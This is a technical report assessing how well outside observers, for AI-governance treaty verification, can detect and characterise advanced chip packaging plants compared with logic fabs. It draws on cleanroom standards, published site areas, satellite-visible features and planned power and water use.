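# Observability of advanced chip packaging plants compared with leading-edge logic fabs

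## What the plants do and what an outside observer looks for

AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, each combine parts from several factories. A logic fab makes the processor chips on silicon wafers. Memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a vertical stack of DRAM chips that sits beside the processor. An advanced packaging plant joins the processor and memory into one unit with very dense wiring. The dominant packaging method is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. "CoWoS-class" refers to CoWoS and rivals' equivalents.

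Several groups of researchers have drafted international agreements that would limit or supervise AI development. Most of these agreements depend on knowing how many accelerators exist and where new ones come from. That knowledge depends partly on observability, which is how well an outsider can detect a plant, identify its type, and characterise its activity and output without entering it. Writers on the subject usually have in mind leading-edge logic fabs, which run the newest manufacturing generations. Packaging plants and memory-stacking plants are different factories, and there is no reason to assume that an outsider can observe them equally well.

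### From wafer to finished accelerator

Semiconductor production can involve more than a thousand process steps, according to an OECD figure cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). An outside observer needs to consider only seven stages.

Chip production starts in the logic fab, where machines deposit, pattern and etch layers on a silicon wafer to form transistors and the wires between them. The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints patterns with light of very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML builds EUV machines. According to the research institute Epoch AI, the main accelerators of 2025 are made on process generations between 3 and 5 nanometres, including TSMC's 4N and 4NP for Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips and 3 nm for AMD's MI350.

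In parallel, a memory fab makes DRAM wafers with the same broad families of tools. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* lists three producers of HBM: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Stacked chips need vertical metal connections to communicate, so the maker adds through-silicon vias (TSVs). *Is 3D chip technology the next growth engine for performance improvement?* (2024) reports that TSVs are between 1 and 10 micrometres across in current processes. To make a via, the maker drills a hole into the silicon, lines it with insulator and fills it with metal. At some point the maker must also thin the wafer and process its back. *3D MPSoC with On-Chip Cache Support* (2025) compares three sequences for these steps. In "via-first" and "via-middle" flows, the hole is made early, while the wafer is still at the fab. In a "via-last" flow, it is made after the circuits are complete and the wafer has been thinned,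 so a different plant could do it. The line between fab work and packaging work therefore depends partly on a process choice that an outside observer cannot see.

A stacking plant thins finished DRAM wafers, cuts them into chips, then stacks and bonds the chips into HBM and tests it. Makers can test each layer before bonding to avoid adding a bad chip to a good stack.

The interposer is the thin wiring layer on which the processor and memory sit. *Chiplet-Gym* (2024) explains that the interposer in CoWoS is typically passive, meaning it routes signals but contains no logic. In the common silicon version, TSVs carry external connections down through the interposer. *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (2026) gives dimensions for the Hedwig interposer, which links the compute chips of a research processor to their HBM. Its memory wires are 2.5 micrometres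 wide and repeat every 4.1 micrometres, whereas the tightest wires in a leading-edge logic chip repeat every few tens of nanometres. Commercial interposers can have finer wires than Hedwig, but a plant can still print them without EUV, which is the main difference in equipment between packaging plants and leading-edge fabs. A packaging plant with its own interposer line has lithography, etching and deposition tools, but they are older and cheaper types than a leading-edge fab uses.

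In the next step, called "chip-on-wafer", machines place the logic chips and HBM stacks on the interposer while it is still part of a wafer. They join them through microbumps, tiny metal contacts (the openings for them on Hedwig are 45 micrometres wide). TSMC's *HPC Wafer Level System Integration* describes CoWoS as a "chip-last" process, meaning the wiring is made before the chips are attached. The assembly is then mounted on an organic substrate, a small circuit board, through larger solder joints called C4 bumps. *ATMPlace* (2025) describes this layered structure. By this point the finest joints are hidden. *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (2026), a study of X-ray images of Nvidia's P100, found that the microbumps and the wiring directly beneath them were the hardest region to inspect. Electrical testing of the finished package is the last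 stage before server assembly.

| Stage | Where it normally happens | Wafer-fab tools? |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafer | Leading-edge logic fab | Yes, including EUV |
| DRAM wafer | Memory fab | Yes |
| Memory stack | Stacking plant, usually the memory maker's own | For thinning, polishing and work on the vias |
| Interposer | Packaging plant or an older wafer fab | Yes, without EUV |
| Chip-on-wafer bonding | Advanced packaging plant | For bumps, thinning and cleaning |
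| Mounting on substrate | Packaging plant or OSAT | Few |
| Final test | Packaging plant or OSAT | No; electrical testers |

An OSAT is a company that assembles and tests chips under contract. The middle column describes common practice, but some firms divide the work differently. The industry calls wafer processing "front-end" and assembly "back-end", but the boundary is blurred. TSMC classes CoWoS as back-end and SoIC, its method for stacking chips directly on one another, as front-end, although both are packaging in the ordinary sense. Most of the work in either kind of plant happens in cleanrooms, which the industry grades by the number of particles allowed in the air. A lower ISO number means cleaner air. ISO 5 corresponds to the old Class 100, and ISO 7 to the old Class 10,000.

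### Why a verifier would watch both

An observer has good reason to watch logic fabs, because advanced logic chips are scarce, few companies can make them, and packaging capacity is no use to a state that has no logic chips to package. But a leading-edge fab mostly makes chips for uses other than AI. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic production in 2025, compared with more than 90% of CoWoS capacity and more than 90% of HBM by value. Phones, PCs and networking equipment account for much of the remaining logic, whereas HBM and advanced packaging serve AI almost exclusively, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*.

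An observer who establishes that a building is a CoWoS-class plant, and that it is busy, has learned a good deal about accelerator production, while the same knowledge about a logic fab leaves most of the question open. Epoch puts the relevant yearly supply of advanced logic at 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. If fabs moved one percentage point of that from phone processors to accelerators, AI designers would gain some 33,000 wafers, about a twelfth of what the four used in 2025, and the building, the power bill and the number of lorries at the gate could all stay the same. A CoWoS plant has much less room for a hidden shift of this kind.

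Epoch's shares are estimates. Its analysts infer chip volumes from company revenue and assumed prices, then run a simulation over the uncertain inputs. The gap between 12% and 90% is too wide for errors in these estimates to close. A more serious limitation is that the figures describe 2025 chips. Future designs could avoid CoWoS by using Intel's EMIB, which connects chips through small silicon bridges in the substrate and needs no separate interposer. EMIB counts as CoWoS-class here, so the point would still hold for the category, even where it fails for TSMC's process. An accelerator without HBM, however, might not need this kind of packaging.

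Packaging also comes later than wafer fabrication. In Epoch's model, logic chips leave the wafer stage roughly 16 weeks before an accelerator ships, and CoWoS packaging takes place roughly 8 weeks before. A verifier who can observe both stages has two chances to count the same product, but bare chips could go elsewhere during the roughly two months between them.

### Detecting, identifying and characterising

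Observability has three levels. Detecting a plant means noticing that it exists, for instance when two satellite pictures taken a year apart show a field and then a large hall with heavy equipment on the roof. Identifying it means establishing what kind of factory it is, for instance that the hall contains a CoWoS line and not a logic fab or a display factory. Characterising it means working out what it does and how much, such as whether it finishes 10,000 or 40,000 interposer wafers a month.

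An observer who can detect a facility may not be able to identify it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect satellites to be able to spot the construction of data centres and fabs. They add that imagery is unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others, and that even telling data centres from other industrial buildings may be difficult, except perhaps by their cooling equipment.

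A signature is a trace of a plant that can be measured from outside, such as its cooling equipment, heat, water use or power connection. It is more useful when fewer unrelated buildings share it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which needs about 10 megawatts and large cooling towers but fits in roughly 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a data centre that small with large cooling towers stands out. Among larger buildings the share is 43%, and a cooling tower is weak evidence. Large semiconductor plants fall in this larger size class, so an analyst needs something more specific than the presence of cooling to tell one type of chip factory from another.

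For logic fabs, EUV machines are a well-known example of such a specific item. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that an inspector who finds them knows what class of chip the site can make, and can use the floor area or the number of lithography machines to estimate the site's maximum output. The EUV machines are enough for identification, and the floor area and machine count help with characterisation. An outside observer can see only the floor area, and only roughly. The CoWoS process does not need EUV, so at a CoWoS plant even an inspector would lack the most telling of these clues.

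Characterisation is hard even where nobody is hiding anything. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI relies on outside estimates, which put it at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, up from 13,000 to 16,000 two years earlier. For logic, Epoch could divide the revenue TSMC reports for each manufacturing generation by estimated wafer prices. Outsiders can therefore infer more about logic output than about packaging output from TSMC's accounts, but neither method gives the output of a particular building.

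An outside observer also looks for the date of tool move-in, when crews begin to install production equipment in the finished building. A new plant's progress toward production is best measured from that date, because an empty building produces nothing.

An agreement would change the observer's task. Under most designs, each state would submit declarations, which are formal statements of a plant's location, purpose, capacity and output. Other parties then know where a declared plant is and what it is supposed to be, and must check whether the declaration is true. If a plant is undeclared, they must first find it. An undeclared production line inside a declared building falls between these cases. The International Atomic Energy Agency handles the nuclear equivalent through design information verification, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests a similar check that data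 centres contain no hidden rooms.

National technical means are satellites and other methods of collecting information that a state can use without the other side's permission. Wasil and colleagues use a broad definition that includes whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. In the Cold War treaties SALT I, the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and START I, the parties promised not to interfere with each other's means of verification. These tools work on both declared and undeclared plants, but they cannot observe what happens inside.

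### Which plants the existing proposals would monitor

The earlier proposals concentrate on fabs. Wasil and colleagues list remote sensing as a way to find unauthorised semiconductor manufacturing, but the detail they give is about the heat of data centres, and their passage on factory inspections is about lithography. Scher and Thiergart cover more of the supply chain. They would have key producers register their facilities, require records whenever components change hands, send inspectors into fabs, and use intelligence agencies to look for unregistered plants. Such a registry could easily include packaging plants, but Scher and Thiergart leave the details of tracking chip production to future work and describe their feasibility ratings as quick, low-confidence estimates. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, again deal only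 with fabs. States would watch for new ones, inspect existing ones, and confirm a shutdown through satellite images and electricity data.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a plan to register accelerators "at the point of manufacture", which could mean the fab or the packaging plant.

The clearest reference to packaging is in the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Article VI would place HBM fabrication, logic fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly under monitoring, and would halt AI chip production at any facility where monitoring is not feasible. The notes to the article, which also accompany the version on the If Anyone Builds It website, recommend starting with HBM, logic chips and the steps that follow, along with key inputs such as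 EUV machines. The definition of a production facility and the monitoring methods are left to an annex that has not been written. The paper also notes that present AI chips would be recognisable by their large HBM capacity. Chips lack this feature until a packaging plant attaches the memory, which is a reason to monitor packaging that the paper does not state.

Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals into categories. Six of the eight include some form of chip production tracking and three include fab inspections, but packaging has no category of its own. Because they merged similar measures, the lack of a packaging category is weak evidence on its own, but it fits the pattern in the proposals themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten base their own case for monitoring on the small number of fabs, packaging facilities and HBM producers, and on their judgement that a covert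 fab could not make frontier AI chips today. A small number of known plants makes a register easy to compile, but it does not settle whether an outsider would notice a new one.

The proposals mostly treat chip production as a whole, so a comparison of packaging plants with fabs has to draw on company announcements, environmental filings, building specifications and equipment lists. These documents are meant for investors, regulators and contractors, and they describe plants that their owners were happy to advertise. The figures therefore show how visible each kind of plant is when nobody tries to conceal it.

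## Cleanrooms, floor area and the shape of the site

Semiconductor plants need far cleaner air than most factories, but satellites cannot image the cleanrooms inside. An outside observer can see only the roof, the size and height of the buildings, and the land around them, so cleanliness affects observability only if it changes one of these.

### How clean the air has to be

The ISO standard for cleanrooms limits the number of particles in each cubic metre of air, and each step up in class number allows ten times as many. An ISO 3 room may contain 35 particles of half a micrometre or larger per cubic metre, an ISO 5 room 3,520 and an ISO 7 room 352,000. These limits appear in *Clean Spaces*, a handbook chapter from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers.

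According to ASHRAE, most chipmakers since the mid-1990s have required ISO 3 or cleaner for wafer fabs and ISO 5 to 8 for auxiliary manufacturing rooms. The reference site EESemi, which uses the older scale, gives Class 10 or cleaner for wafer processing and Class 10,000 (ISO 7) for conventional assembly until the chip is sealed in its casing. The particle limit for an ISO 7 assembly hall is ten thousand times that for an ISO 3 fab.

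Advanced packaging lies between these two. Stephen Rothrock heads ATREG, a firm that brokers sales of semiconductor plants. In *Advanced Packaging at a Facility Crossroad* (2026), he wrote that OSATs have traditionally worked at Class 10,000, while hybrid bonding and other advanced techniques need Class 1,000 (ISO 6) or better. Hybrid bonding joins two chips copper to copper, without solder. EESemi's figure supports his figure for OSATs, but his threshold for hybrid bonding looks too lenient. Vardaman, who runs the packaging research firm TechSearch International, puts the minimum at Class 100 (ISO 5) in *The Quest for 3D Hybrid Bonding* (2025).

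Hybrid bonding needs very clean air because it has no solder to absorb small faults. Two polished surfaces are pressed together, and a particle between them leaves a void. Vardaman reproduces figures from the equipment maker KLA comparing hybrid bonding with the solder microbumps used in CoWoS. Microbump bonding needs an alignment accuracy of roughly 3 to 10 micrometres, and the defects that matter are micrometres in size. Hybrid bonding needs accuracy better than 0.3 micrometres, and smaller defects matter. *Investigation of Wafer Dicing and Cleaning Processes for Die-to-die Oxide direct Bonding*, a feasibility study on individual chips, found that particle control was the main bottleneck.

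These tolerances suggest that about ISO 6 is clean enough for CoWoS bonding, and that the rooms for printing interposer wiring probably need ISO 5. Both are inferences, and TSMC's specifications could be stricter. One building can also contain several cleanroom classes. TSMC's Zhunan packaging plant handles both CoWoS and SoIC, which includes a hybrid-bonded version.

### Why sealed carriers blur the difference

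An inspector who measures a plant's cleanroom class with a particle counter could still misjudge the plant, because modern fabs keep the cleanest air around the wafer and allow dirtier air elsewhere in the room. Wafers travel in a front-opening unified pod (FOUP), a sealed box that docks with a port on each machine. Behind the port is a minienvironment, a small enclosure with its own filtered air, so the wafer need not be exposed to the room's air. The Engineer's *Clean breakthrough* describes how an earlier type of pod let the rest of a facility operate at a much lower standard of cleanliness.

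How much lower is a matter of judgement. Hogan's *Keeping big wafers clean* (1999) describes tests in which engineers at Sematech, a chipmakers' research consortium, passed wafers between pods and machine ports in Class 10,000 rooms, the class of a conventional assembly hall. The process still met its limit of 0.09 added particles per wafer pass, counting particles of 0.09 micrometres or larger. M+W Zander, a company that builds fabs, nevertheless advised customers to use rooms no worse than Class 300. At the time, the smallest chip features were about 180 nanometres across, and smaller particles can ruin a leading-edge chip today. The tests support the principle but do not establish what class current fabs use.

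Packaging plants have adopted some of the same methods. TSMC describes automated material handling in its packaging fabs and software that tracks individual chips. But sealed carriers help less once a machine starts cutting wafers, because the cutting itself releases particles. A hybrid-bonding room could therefore need cleaner ambient air than a logic fab that keeps its wafers in pods, though an inspector might expect the opposite.

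### From airflow to roof equipment

Cleaner rooms usually need more airflow. ASHRAE explains that a room at ISO 5 or cleaner typically has filters across the whole ceiling, so that air moves straight down past the machines and ideally leaves through a perforated floor. A room at ISO 6 to 8 can have fewer filters and let the filtered air mix with the air already in the room.

A cleanroom with a floor of 10,000 square metres and a height of 4 metres holds 40,000 cubic metres of air. If air descends over the whole floor at 0.4 metres a second, the fans move 4,000 cubic metres a second, or 360 room volumes an hour. This is realistic for a typical ISO 3 room, for which Semiconductor Digest gives four to seven complete filtrations a minute, or 240 to 420 an hour. At 60 air changes an hour, a plausible rate for a less clean packaging hall, the flow in the same room is about 670 cubic metres a second.

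Fan power equals airflow times the pressure that the fans supply, divided by their efficiency. With an assumed pressure of 200 pascals and an overall efficiency of 50%, the two cases work out as follows:

- full downward flow: 4,000 × 200 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6 megawatts
- 60 air changes an hour: 670 × 200 ÷ 0.5 = about 0.27 megawatts

Doubling the pressure would double both results and leave the ratio at six to one. In practice the gap may be much smaller. ASHRAE cites measurements in which working cleanrooms used less air than the recommended rates, and describes controls that can cut the flow to between a half and a quarter of normal when the air is clean. A quarter of 4,000 is 1,000 cubic metres a second, only 50% more than the packaging hall. One of the engineers in Hogan's article points out that a plant that relaxes its cleanroom class must still move enough air to keep the temperature steady.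 Air that warms by 5°C crossing the packaging hall would carry away about 4 megawatts of heat. If the machines give off more than that and no other system removes the excess, the fans must run faster, whatever the cleanroom class.

An outside observer would notice little of this difference, because a cleanroom recirculates most of its air. Fans draw the air out through the floor or side walls and push it back into the room through the ceiling filters. The plant takes in outdoor "makeup" air mainly to replace what it exhausts and to keep the room at a slightly higher pressure than its surroundings. If the machines in each of the two rooms exhaust 100 cubic metres a second, both roofs need intakes for slightly more than that, even though the flow inside one room is six times that in the other.

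A satellite image of either plant could show makeup-air units, exhaust fans and stacks, scrubbers that wash acids and toxic gases out of the exhaust, and chillers or cooling towers. The amount of equipment depends more on the chemistry and heat of the process than on the cleanroom class. A logic fab etches, cleans and deposits layers many times, so it should have more scrubbers and stacks per square metre of cleanroom. A packaging plant that etches vias and plates copper needs some of the same equipment, but should need less of it for the same cleanroom area. An analyst would therefore have to compare the roof with those of known plants, and some of the equipment may be under cover.

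### What companies publish about their sites

Published areas are easier to compare, although companies do not always count the same thing.

| Plant | Site | Total floor area | Cleanroom | Advertised wafers a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Fab 18, three phases (2018 plan) | 42 ha | 950,000 m² | over 160,000 m² | over 1 million |
| TSMC Fab 18, eight phases | nearly 100 ha | disputed | about 464,000 m² | – |
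| TSMC Zhunan (packaging) | 14.3 ha | – | – | about 1 million |
| Amkor Vietnam (packaging) | 23 ha | 136,000 m² | disputed | – |
| Amkor Arizona (packaging, under construction) | 42 ha | 167,000 m² in phase 1 | about 70,000 m² in two phases | – |

The top row comes from TSMC's (2018) announcement of the start of work on Fab 18, its plant in Tainan for 5-nanometre and later 3-nanometre chips. The fab has since grown to eight phases. Evertiq's *TSMC kickstarts 3nm volume production* gives 58,000 square metres of cleanroom for each phase, about double that of a standard logic fab, which would make 464,000 square metres across all eight. Global Taiwan Institute's *Taiwan as a “Macro-City” Designed for Chip Manufacturing* (2026) puts the whole site at nearly 100 hectares, but gives a total interior area of only 410,669 square metres. If Evertiq's figure is right, this interior area must be wrong,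 because the cleanrooms alone would exceed it. TSMC also planned more than twice that much floor area for the first three phases.

*TSMC Opens Advanced Backend Packaging Fab for AI and HPC Products* (Shilov, 2023) reports the Zhunan fab's site area, its wafer capacity and more than 10 million hours of testing a year. TSMC described the cleanroom only as larger than those of all its other advanced packaging fabs combined.

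Amkor, a large American OSAT, has enlarged its Arizona project since announcing it. TrendForce's *Amkor Breaks Ground on USD 7 Billion Advanced Semiconductor Packaging Facility* (2025) reports that the site grew from 56 to 104 acres (42 hectares). The original plan included 46,000 square metres of cleanroom. At the groundbreaking, Amkor (2025) announced more than 750,000 square feet (about 70,000 square metres).

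The figures for Amkor's Vietnamese plant contradict one another. When the factory opened, Amkor (2023) said it would have 200,000 square metres of cleanroom. Tom's Hardware's *Amkor Builds $1.6 Billion Advanced Chip Packaging Factory* repeated the number and noted that GlobalFoundries, a large contract chipmaker, had about 52,000 square metres at its Dresden fab in 2021 and 255,000 company-wide. Later press coverage described the 46,000 square metres of the first Arizona plan as more than twice the size of the Vietnamese site, which implies less than 23,000 in Vietnam.

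The larger cleanroom figure, 200,000 square metres, cannot describe the present building because it exceeds the total floor area. Amkor's annual report for 2025 lists the entire Vietnamese facility at 1,467,000 square feet, or about 136,000 square metres. Before the opening, Tri Duc (2023) gave a larger area for the whole factory, 176,500 square metres, in *Amkor Technology's Vietnam semiconductor packaging factory to begin operations in October*, but that is also less than 200,000. The 200,000 figure could refer to a later stage, since Amkor said from the start that the site had room for expansion.

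A mix-up of units is another possible explanation. Two hundred thousand square feet is about 18,600 square metres, and the 500,000 square feet of the first Arizona plan is two and a half times that. Amkor may have written metres where it meant feet, or the press may have compared 500,000 square feet with 200,000 square metres as if the units matched. In the second case, the smaller estimate for Vietnam comes from that error and is not independent evidence.

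The cleanroom share of floor area at other plants gives a rough check. It was about 17% in the 2018 plan for Fab 18. In Arizona it cannot exceed 42%, the share if the second phase added no floor area. Applied to Vietnam's 136,000 square metres, these shares give 23,000 to 57,000 square metres of cleanroom. An analyst without access to the building could not narrow this range much further.

### Area as a clue to the type of plant

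These figures only partly support the common assumption that packaging plants are small. Amkor's Arizona site is as large as the one TSMC planned for Fab 18 in 2018. Its cleanroom will be larger than a single Fab 18 phase and more than twice the size of a standard logic fab, going by Evertiq's comparison. Among smaller sites, Finviz's *AI Gold Rush Sends Taiwan Semiconductor Racing To Build Another Mega Factory* describes a new TSMC fab planned for 15.46 hectares in Tainan, about one hectare more than the Zhunan packaging plant. An analyst who knew only the site area could mistake one kind of plant for the other.

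The ratio of floor area to land area separates the examples better. In its 2018 plan, Fab 18 had 2.3 square metres of floor for each square metre of land. Amkor's plant in Vietnam has 0.6, and the first phase of its Arizona plant will have 0.4. The difference is partly due to the stacked levels of a logic fab, but also to land prices and unfinished sites. TSMC builds in crowded science parks, while Amkor has bought or leased room to grow. Zhunan, a packaging plant that TSMC built on Taiwanese land, would be the fairest test, but neither TSMC's description nor Shilov's report gives its floor area.

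The size of a fab's cleanroom is uncertain even when its floor area is known exactly. According to the Global Taiwan Institute, the cleanroom takes up 20 to 25% of the floor area in a fab like Fab 18, while TSMC's plan implies 17%. In a building of 950,000 square metres, the difference between 17% and 25% is more than 75,000 square metres, which is larger than the whole cleanroom planned for Arizona.

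### The plant area behind 100,000 accelerators a year

An agreement would probably focus more on output than on buildings. Analysts can use the geometry of the chips to estimate the wafers and floor space needed to produce a given number of accelerators.

The reticle limit is the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. SemiAnalysis' *Advanced Packaging Part 2* gives it as 33 by 26 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. Nvidia's V100 processor, at 815 square millimetres, nearly fills it. Interposers are larger than the limit, so TSMC joins several exposures to make them up to three times that size.

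A square interposer with the area of three reticles is about 51 millimetres on a side. Sixteen fit on a 300-millimetre wafer in a four-by-four grid, whose diagonal is 288 millimetres. A square interposer with the area of two reticles is about 41 millimetres on a side. Twenty-nine of these fit, in a five-by-five grid with one more at the middle of each edge. These counts are geometric estimates, and a real layout could differ by a few.

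For logic chips, a standard approximation divides the wafer's area by the chip's area and subtracts the partial chips at the edge:

chips per wafer ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one chip. For a chip of 815 square millimetres, this gives 87 − 23, or about 63 whole chips. Assuming 70% of them work, each wafer yields about 44 usable chips, though the working share depends heavily on the age of the process.

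The table applies these counts to two designs, one with a single large logic chip and one with two. In the larger design, the logic chips occupy 1,630 of the interposer's 2,574 square millimetres, leaving the rest for memory stacks.

| For 100,000 accelerators a year | One logic chip, two-reticle interposer | Two logic chips, three-reticle interposer |
|---|---|---|
| Interposer wafers a month | about 290 | about 520 |
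| Logic wafers a month | about 190 | about 380 |
| Packaging cleanroom | 80–190 m² | 150–340 m² |
| Logic cleanroom | 360–550 m² | 730–1,100 m² |

The wafer counts assume no losses in packaging. Any loss would raise both of them, since a failed package wastes its logic chips too.

Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* gives the capacity of TSMC's first 3-nanometre process as around 60,000 wafer starts a month, spread over two or three phases of Fab 18. At 58,000 square metres of cleanroom a phase, that is 1.9 to 2.9 square metres for each logic wafer started per month. TSMC's original plan for Fab 18 gives 1.9 square metres.

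The packaging estimate is weaker because it requires a guess at the size of Zhunan's cleanroom. The planned cleanroom equals about 17% of the site area in Arizona and 38% in the 2018 plan for Fab 18. If Zhunan's share falls between them, its cleanroom covers 24,000 to 54,000 square metres, or 0.3 to 0.65 square metres per wafer of monthly capacity. The result would be too low if TSMC makes some of the interposers for Zhunan in another fab. Zhunan's capacity also covers several packaging methods, and a wafer that needs only light processing counts the same as a CoWoS wafer.

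These areas are shares of very large plants. A separate factory would need more than a few hundred square metres, because it would have to fit at least one of every machine, along with corridors, support rooms and spare capacity. Packaging 100,000 accelerators at an existing site would change the site very little. The larger design would use less than 1% of TSMC's estimated CoWoS capacity at the end of 2025, a share too small for an analyst to detect by measuring roofs.

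### Fewer wafers or less work on each one

In both designs, a packaging plant handles more wafers for each accelerator than a logic fab does, because an interposer has to be larger than the logic chips that sit on it. Wafer volume therefore doesn't explain why packaging takes less space. Based on Epoch AI's estimates for 2025, TSMC could package about twice as many wafers in a year at its year-end rate as the four largest AI chip designers used for logic. The comparison is loose, since capacity was lower earlier in the year.

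Packaging must therefore take up less space per wafer. Zhunan and the first three phases of Fab 18 have similar advertised capacities, about one million wafers a year, but Zhunan has a third of the land. For the two-chip accelerator, packaging needs about 1.4 times as many wafers as logic and about 0.34 times as much land per wafer, so it needs roughly half as much land overall.

Packaging probably needs less floor area per wafer because each wafer makes fewer passes through the machines. A passive interposer has no transistors, so it skips most of the layers that a logic wafer needs. Step counts can't reliably confirm this, because TSMC also describes packaging as having thousands of process steps, and companies may count placing a chip, inspecting it and recording the result as separate steps. Smaller machines and shorter processing times would also reduce floor area, and public figures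 don't separate these effects from that of fewer steps. The difference in floor area also includes any saving from a denser building at Zhunan.

### What an analyst can tell from optical images

An ordinary warehouse is the easiest building to rule out. It usually has loading docks along one or more walls, a mostly bare roof and few pipes or tanks. A working semiconductor plant has cooling equipment, exhaust stacks, chemical storage, water treatment and a substantial electrical connection. But before contractors install this equipment, a packaging hall can resemble a warehouse of the same size, so one early image may not be enough to tell them apart.

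A gas yard, the group of tanks and pipes that supplies nitrogen, hydrogen and other gases, does not by itself identify a wafer fab, because packaging plants can use similar gases. In its annual report, Amkor warns investors of a fire risk from the highly flammable gases it uses to prepare wafers for flip-chip packaging, in which chips attach face-down through metal bumps. A large gas yard may suggest a fab, but a small one fits either kind of plant. In an industrial park, the supplier may also pipe gas from a shared site outside the plant. Water treatment facilities can also be hard to link to a single plant. At Fab 18, a treatment centre stands next to the plant, and the water reclamation network serves the science park.

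The building's levels are probably the best structural clue. The Global Taiwan Institute describes large fabs as "vertical sandwiches", with the cleanroom in the middle and a sub-fab below it for pumps, power and pipework. The sub-fab has about twice the cleanroom's area, so the building needs several tall floors. An analyst can estimate the building's height from its shadow, which is as long as the building is high when the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. Images taken before the roof goes on are more informative because they can show the column spacing and the deep floor beneath the future cleanroom.

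Height is most useful for telling a leading-edge fab from a conventional assembly plant. It is less useful for identifying an advanced packaging plant with hybrid bonding, which, like a fab, may need a full filter ceiling and space under the floor for returning air. Where land is scarce, a company may also put ordinary packaging on several floors. A tall building with heavy roof equipment therefore suggests wafer processing, but it could be a logic fab, a memory fab or an advanced packaging plant.

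Very large sites are less ambiguous. Fab 18 has eight phases on nearly 100 hectares, with enclosed tracks that carry wafers between them. Neither Zhunan nor the Amkor sites come close to that size, so an analyst who saw a complex like Fab 18 could reasonably conclude that it was a wafer fab, but would still be unsure whether it made logic or memory. Even an inspector who found EUV machines inside could not be sure, because makers of advanced DRAM use them too. An outside observer cannot see these machines, although each is about the size of a double-decker bus and Global Taiwan Institute expects a large fab to hold more than 60. A small building is not reliable evidence of packaging either, because on a large fab site it may be an office, a warehouse or a packaging line.

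Optical images are weakest at telling one packaging plant from another. Tom's Hardware expected Amkor's Vietnamese factory to integrate HBM into advanced packages, but Amkor said the factory would begin with memory and "system in package" products, which combine several chips in one unit and are common in phones and watches. ITPC's *Amkor Technology to triple factory output in Vietnam*, from a Vietnamese government trade office, puts output at 420 million items a year. This is far more than any plausible number of accelerators and suggests mostly small consumer parts. An analyst with only satellite images would see the same halls and roof equipment whichever product the plant made.

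## Electricity, heat, water and emissions

A satellite image can show that a plant has cooling equipment and a large power connection, but not how much electricity or water the plant uses. That usage is a better guide to activity than the buildings are, because processing every wafer takes both. The most useful public figures come from the environmental reviews that Taiwan requires before a developer can build.

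### Where each plant uses electricity and water

*From Silicon Shield to Carbon Lock-in?* (Roussilhe, Pirson and colleagues, 2022) divides a fab's electricity use between process tools and supporting facilities, such as ventilation, air cleaning, water purification and cooling. EUV machines use a lot of electricity because only a tiny fraction of the energy they draw reaches the wafer as usable light. Etching and deposition machines use electrical power to turn gas into plasma, and vacuum pumps run continuously to keep their chambers nearly empty. Chillers supply cold water that carries the heat away. Between steps, machines rinse the wafer with ultrapure water, which comes from a treatment plant that removes almost all salts, organic matter and particles.

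A packaging plant uses a different mix of processes from a leading-edge logic fab. *From Rice Fields to AI Chips*, SemiVision Research's industry newsletter article on TSMC's packaging site at Chiayi, lists lithography, electroplating, cleaning, grinding, bonding, laser cutting, moulding and final test. Electroplating passes a current through a copper solution, and the wafer must then be rinsed. Water cools the grinding wheels and washes away silicon dust. Bonding machines and ovens heat the parts to melt solder, and other ovens cure the underfill, a resin that fills the gaps around the joints.

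Testing uses power because the processor has to run during the test. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw about 70 megawatts, or 700 watts each. Zhunan's 10 million hours of testing a year would keep about 1,100 testers running around the clock. If each tester held one H100 at full power, the chips would draw about 0.8 megawatts. The testers and their cooling could multiply that several times, but testing would still be a small part of a 100-megawatt load.

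SemiVision Research believes that advanced packaging generally needs less electricity and water than the most advanced wafer processing. Roussilhe and colleagues left packaging out of their survey of Taiwanese manufacturers partly because earlier work suggested that its impact was smaller. Neither source gives a figure for the difference.

### Planned power at Chiayi and Kaohsiung

TSMC began production in the first phase of Chiayi Science Park, in southern Taiwan, in June 2026, according to 于 (2026), *嘉義科學園區2期基地啟動 打造全球先進封裝重鎮*. The second phase is under construction next door. It will need an estimated 338 megawatts of power and an average of 40,000 tonnes of water a day, according to its environmental statement, as reported in *台積電新先進封裝續留嘉義 擬在二期園區投產* on 聯合新聞網, the website of Taiwan's United Daily News. The site covers 89.58 hectares, of which 41.66 are for production and the rest are for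 roads, utilities and other public facilities.

These are totals for an industrial park. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to build 3 more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi Science Park* (2026) reports three TSMC plants on the site. If they took the whole allocation, they would average 113 megawatts, 13,300 tonnes of water a day and 13.9 hectares of production land each. That land area would be close to the Zhunan plant's 14.3 hectares. The 113 megawatts is an upper estimate of the average because other companies may take a share. 于 reports that medical, aerospace and precision-machinery firms will also move into the park.

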